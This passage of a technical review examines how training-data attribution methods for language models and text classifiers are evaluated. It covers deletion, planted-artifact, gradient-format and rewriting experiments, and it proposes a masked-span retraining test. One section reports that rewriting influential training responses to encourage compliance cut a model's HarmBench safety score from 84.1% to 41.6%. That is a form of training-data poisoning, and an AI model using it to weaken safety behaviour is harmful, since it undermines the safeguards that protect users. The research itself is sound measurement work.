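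Even this test can't show why a unit matters. In *TAME*, dropping the loss on the top-scored 40% of tokens nearly eliminated misaligned answers from a small Llama model. In a small Qwen model, it cut them from 4.5% to 0.1%, compared with 6.4% after dropping random tokens. But the scores have a correlation of 0.68 with surprisal, a measure of how improbable each token was under the original model. The random control removed the same number of tokens but probably much less of the loss. Dropping the most surprising 40% of tokens, without using attribution scores, might have had the same effect.

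Tests that delete whole examples can't detect when a method finds the right texts but highlights the wrong words. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* uses this kind of test, as do Yeh and colleagues in their work on word-embedding influence. With a planted artifact, the researcher knows the correct source and can check the highlighted words as well as the retrieved texts. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* gives an example from its invented routing rules. With the ordinary loss, the highest-scored tokens in one relevant document were the names of irrelevant items, and the document ranked 1,499th out of 1,500. With the log-odds loss, the top tokens were the words that gave the answer, and the document ranked 12th. But a method can also find a planted token by looking for matching words or similar representations, without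 measuring influence.

*DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for language models, combines planting with deletion. Its training data contain false facts, such as ones that replace Italy with Canada. Retrained models repeated the false facts less often when the ten highest-ranked examples for each entity were removed than when simpler baselines chose the examples to remove. This shows that the models depended on the retrieved examples, but again does not show which words in them mattered.

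Agreement tests are much weaker. A method that ignores the classifier and returns random training texts with the test text's label would score 100% on label agreement. Semantic agreement, which Zhang and colleagues introduced, has a similar weakness, because a search for similar phrases would score well even if the classifier had learned its behaviour from other texts.

Masking a word in the test text can't show that a method retrieved the wrong training texts, because the result is the same whichever texts it retrieved. User studies measure whether an explanation helps people with a task, but a false explanation can also help. For example, if the task is to find planted adjectives, a heatmap that always highlights adjectives will help, whatever the model learned from them.

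The table shows how the main methods performed. "Passed" means the method beat the control in that test, and a dash means no result is known.

| Method | Exact unit changed | Whole examples deleted | Planted artifact | Agreement | Test text masked | User study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked-span influence | No random control | Inconclusive | – | Passed (TracIn++) | – | – |
| Training-feature attribution | Passed (images, one step) | – | Passed (images) | – | Passed | Passed (small study) |
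| Word-embedding influence | No control for the choice of word | Passed | – | – | – | – |
| Segment influence | Passed (linear model) | – | Passed | Passed | – | – |
| Position-wise influence | – | Passed (language model) | Passed (language model) | – | – | – |
| *TAME*'s token score | Passed (language models, one seed) | – | – | – | – | – |

None of the passes in the first column comes from a transformer that gives one label to a whole text. Several of the other passes are also less impressive because simple baselines such as nearest-neighbour search and BM25 did about as well.

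Three evaluations from 2026 examined what affects influence scores. All three used language models and whole examples, but each points to a problem that a test of token scores would have to address.

### Do high-scored texts have the right property?

Natural training data rarely come with a known source for each prediction. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, create one by filtering. They train one model on all the data and another on the data without sentences that have a chosen property, such as a grammatical construction. If only the first model gets a test sentence right, its correct prediction presumably depends on the removed sentences. They then count how many of the ten highest-scored training sentences have the property.

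They trained models with the GPT-2 design on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens and studied four constructions:

- "there" with a quantifier, as in "There are few cars";
- reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself";
- word order in questions, as in "Which girls ran?";
- words such as "anymore", which normally need a negation.

They also studied facts, such as which city is the capital of Poland. For these, they removed every sentence that mentions both the country and the city. For rarer names, they also removed the sentences that mention only one of the two.

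Each test pairs a correct sentence with an incorrect one that is nearly the same, such as "The boy hurt herself". Sindlinger and colleagues rank training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one. Subtracting cancels much of the influence from words the two sentences share.

Filtering worked well for grammar. The largest model's accuracy on words like "anymore" fell from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Filtering worked less well for facts. On 3,221 facts with enough support in Wikipedia, accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%, a net loss of about 103 facts. The filtered model lost 261 facts that the full model knew, so it must have gained about 158 others. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that filtering can remove a competing wrong answer, so that the model answers "Prague" once "Warsaw" is gone. They trained only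 one seed, so some of the 261 losses could also be due to chance.

With the best influence method, the share of top-ten sentences with the right property reached 86% for "there" sentences, 51% for questions and for words like "anymore", and 30% for reflexives. For facts, it reached 35% on a mixed collection of texts and 26% on Wikipedia. BM25 found reflexives perfectly and matched the best influence method on questions, but did worse on the rest. The comparison on facts is unfair to BM25 because the correct and incorrect sentences differ only in the answer, so after the subtraction BM25 searches only for the answer's name. It did much better when it used only the correct sentence.

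Many of the other top sentences were more loosely related to the test. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive but links "boy" with "his". For the Wikipedia facts, 66% of the top sentences for one method, K-FAC, mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. Fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." were also common. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these to scaling every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name in a very short text a lot of weight.

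A heatmap over such a sentence would probably highlight the name. A reader could easily conclude that the model had learned the fact from the sentence, which doesn't state it. Scaling would also distort a ranking of words from different texts, because it would raise the scores of all the words in fragments and lower those in long sentences.

The subtraction seems useful for classifiers too. IF++ similarly compares a test text with a masked version of itself. A researcher could instead compare "the service was slow" with "the service was quick" and look for training spans that affect the two predictions differently.

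Filtering shows that the removed sentences mattered as a group, but the evaluation doesn't test whether the top-ranked sentences themselves mattered. A method that picked ten of the removed sentences at random would get a perfect score.

### Do gradients follow format or meaning?

Two training examples can have similar gradients because they are about the same thing or because their answers look alike. In most datasets we can't tell these two causes apart, since questions of the same kind tend to have answers in the same format. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) separate them in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* by rewriting the same questions with different answer formats.

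Researchers took questions from five benchmarks, covering trivia, reading, school maths, science and code, and wrote each set in seven formats, making 35 datasets. The formats fall into three classes: a yes-or-no judgement, a choice from four options, and JSON, a structured data format. For each pair of datasets, they took 64 examples from each, computed gradients using only the loss on the answer, and averaged the cosine similarity between the two sets of gradients.

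Noisy gradients have a low cosine even when two datasets pull the model in the same direction, so Kim and colleagues correct for this:

$$\tilde c(A,B) = \frac{\hat c(A,B)}{\sqrt{c_A\,c_B}},$$

where $\hat c(A,B)$ is the average cosine between examples from datasets $A$ and $B$, and $c_A$ and $c_B$ are the average cosines within each dataset.

The corrected cosine was near 0.4 between datasets that had different tasks but the same class of format. It was near zero when the questions were the same but the classes of format differed, about the same as for datasets that shared neither. The pattern held across four model families, from 1 to 13 billion parameters, and from early in pretraining to the finished models.

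The corrected figure describes the average direction of a dataset, so the effect on a single pair of examples can be much smaller. If the average cosine within each dataset were 0.1 (an invented number), a corrected figure of 0.4 would mean an average cosine of only 0.04 between two examples.

Kim and colleagues also examined the examples selected by LESS, a method that chooses fine-tuning data by gradient similarity. For each of three target benchmarks, LESS had selected 5% of a pool of about 270,000 examples. For a multiple-choice benchmark, single-letter answers were 3.7 times as common in the selection as in the pool, but they made up only 0.9% of the pool and so only about 3% of the selection. For a benchmark with short answers, short answers were 1.9 times as common in the selection as in the pool, and they made up nearly half of the selection.

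Kim and colleagues acknowledge that training on the same format often improves benchmark scores, so a preference for format may reflect real influence. Their results are evidence against the assumption that similar gradients indicate a shared skill. They left out the Hessian, whose inverse might weaken this preference if many training examples share a format.

This exact problem can't arise in a text classifier, because every training example has the same answer format. The closest equivalent to the format is the label, because two texts with the same label push the output in the same direction whatever they are about. A test of token scores should therefore compare high-scored spans with random spans from texts with the same label.

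The form of the input could also matter, but Kim and colleagues varied only the answers. A similar experiment for spans could use reviews that praise either the food or the service, using either an adjective or a rating such as "8/10". If a test review praises the food with a rating, the top-scored training spans might be about food or just be ratings. Writing reviews with all four combinations would let a researcher tell which.

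### Changing the text instead of its weight

Deletion may be too weak a test even for whole examples. Luo and colleagues got much stronger effects by rewriting responses than by deleting examples or doubling their weight. They ranked the examples by their influence on 300 questions that a model should decline to answer, for instance because nobody knows the answer. They then replaced the responses in either the most helpful or the most harmful examples with ones that decline to answer. The table shows how often the retrained models declined unanswerable questions.

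| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Most helpful rewritten | Most harmful rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

Rewriting influential examples beat rewriting random ones every time, although by less than two points for the harmful examples on Gemma. The models also became somewhat too cautious. With the harmful examples rewritten, the share of Qwen's refusals that were appropriate fell from 74.6% to 63.8%.

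Rewriting works at both ends of the ranking, probably because the replacement formula depends on the difference between the new gradient and the old one, and a response that declines to answer can be more helpful than the original at either end. A harmful example starts further from such a response, so rewriting it should usually have the larger effect, as it did for three of the four models.

Luo and colleagues calculated this difference with the model and the Hessian held fixed. They found that rewriting raised the influence of both groups, especially that of the harmful examples. The calculation is the same as for masked-span influence, with a new response in place of the masked text. However, they compared only groups of examples. A much better test of the formula would be to rewrite many small sets of examples, retrain on each, and correlate the predicted changes with the measured ones.

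They repeated the comparison for refusals of dangerous requests, using OLMo2-7B. On HarmBench, a set of such requests, the original model scored 84.1% for safety. Deleting the most helpful examples lowered the score to 82.5%, but deleting random examples lowered it further, to 80.6%. When they instead rewrote responses to encourage compliance, the score fell to 63.1% for random examples and 41.6% for the most helpful ones. About half of the drop to 41.6% therefore came from rewriting in general, and half from choosing influential examples. On another set of harmful requests, rewriting the most helpful examples led to only a slightly lower score than rewriting random ones (33.4% against 34.6%). Without the random control, these results would seem to support the influence scores much more strongly than they do.

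For spans, the results suggest that the effect of masking may be hard to detect, because a mask removes information without adding any. Replacing a word with its opposite should have a larger effect. A researcher could change "unfulfilling" to "satisfying" in a negative review, keep the label, and compute the predicted effect from the gradient of the altered text. The altered review would look mislabelled, but the formula allows for that. As a control, the researcher could replace other words of the same kind in the same way.

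### A direct test for a transformer classifier

There appears to be no published experiment that masks single spans in training texts, retrains a transformer classifier and compares the results with the predicted influence. It could work as follows:

1. Train the classifier with 20 random seeds. Compute the masked-span influence of many training spans on 50 test texts, and average each score over the seeds.
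2. Choose 100 spans from across the range of scores, including negative scores and scores near zero. For each one, pick a random span of the same length from the same text.
3. Mask one span at a time, leave the label and everything else unchanged, and retrain with each seed. Each run should have the same starting weights, batches and dropout pattern as the original run with that seed.
4. Subtract the original test loss from the new one for each seed, and average the differences over the seeds.
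5. For each test text, correlate the measured changes with the predicted ones.

This takes 4,020 training runs, less than a tenth of the number that Yeh and colleagues used for their deletions on Toxicity. Each retrained model gives results for all 50 test texts, but the experiment has only 200 separate edits. Pairing the seeds removes much of the noise from training, and it is easier with masking than with deletion because masking doesn't change the number of texts or tokens in any batch.

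Choosing spans from across the range matters because testing only the top spans can't show whether the rest of the ranking is meaningful. The random spans help show whether the method can identify the more influential parts of a review, as well as influential reviews. It has done so if the higher-scored of two spans in the same review also has the larger measured effect.

The experiment also needs a word-overlap baseline. A span could get a point for each word it shares with the test text, or more if the word is rare, and have its total made negative if the two labels differ. If these totals predict the measured changes as well as the influence scores do, computing gradients had no benefit on that dataset.

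A low correlation could mean that the scores are wrong or that the effects are too small to measure. If the measured changes from two halves of the seeds also disagree, the experiment needs more runs or larger edits.

The same retrained models could test the other definitions too. Position-wise and word-embedding scores aren't meant to predict the effect of masking, but many people will read a heatmap as if they were, so it would be useful to measure how inaccurate that reading is.

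### Masking a word in many texts

Masking a single span may have an effect that nobody can measure, because other texts teach the model the same thing. Suppose a word occurs in 200 training texts, and its weight $\theta$ in a very simple model minimises

$$\frac{200}{2}(\theta-1)^2 + \frac{10}{2}\theta^2.$$

Each text pulls the weight towards 1, and a penalty pulls it towards 0. The best value is 200/210, or about 0.952. If we mask the word in one text, the other 199 keep the weight at almost the same value. If we mask it in all 200, the weight falls to 0.

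| Texts in which the word is masked | Actual fall in the weight | Fall predicted by adding influence scores | Training runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00023 | 0.00023 | 7,700 |
| 20 | 0.0050 | 0.0045 | 16 |
| 200 | 0.952 | 0.045 | 1 |

The last column assumes that the difference between two paired runs has a standard deviation of 0.01, and that we want a standard error no larger than half the effect. Masking the word everywhere makes the effect about 4,200 times as large as masking it once, so a single pair of runs is enough. But the sum of the influence scores then underestimates the effect by a factor of 21, because the formula assumes a small change and removing every occurrence of an important word is a large one.

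Masking 20 of the 200 occurrences is a good compromise, because the effect is measurable and the prediction is only about 10% too small. It also allows a stricter test, in which a researcher could mask the 20 occurrences with the highest scores for a test text and, in a separate run, 20 random occurrences of the same word in texts with the same label. Both edits remove the same word equally often, so a larger effect from the first would show that the scores distinguish between occurrences of the same word, which a simple count of shared words can't do.

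For linear models, researchers have already tested predictions about masking words everywhere. In *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels*, Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues (2021) wanted to remove private information from trained models without retraining them. One of their models was a logistic regression that detects spam from the words in an email. They set the inputs for some personal names to zero in every email, which in a linear model is the same as deleting those words, and summed the replacement formula over the affected emails. They did the same for web addresses in a malware detector. With 100 features removed, the updated malware model's losses closely matched those of a retrained one, and they report the same trend for their other datasets. A version without the Hessian was less accurate. Names and web addresses may have mattered little to these predictions, which would keep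 the change small enough for the formula to work.

Warnecke and colleagues also tried the method on an older type of neural language model, trained on *Alice in Wonderland* with an invented telephone number added many times. After the update, the model no longer tended to produce the number. Several replacement texts worked, but some removed the number more thoroughly than others, so a test on spans should also try more than one. The researchers didn't compare the updated model's losses with those of a retrained one, because retraining a neural network gives a different result each time. Paired seeds would make that comparison possible for a transformer classifier. The ratings in IMDB reviews would be a good place to start, since Pezeshkpour and colleagues have already shown that BERT relies on them.
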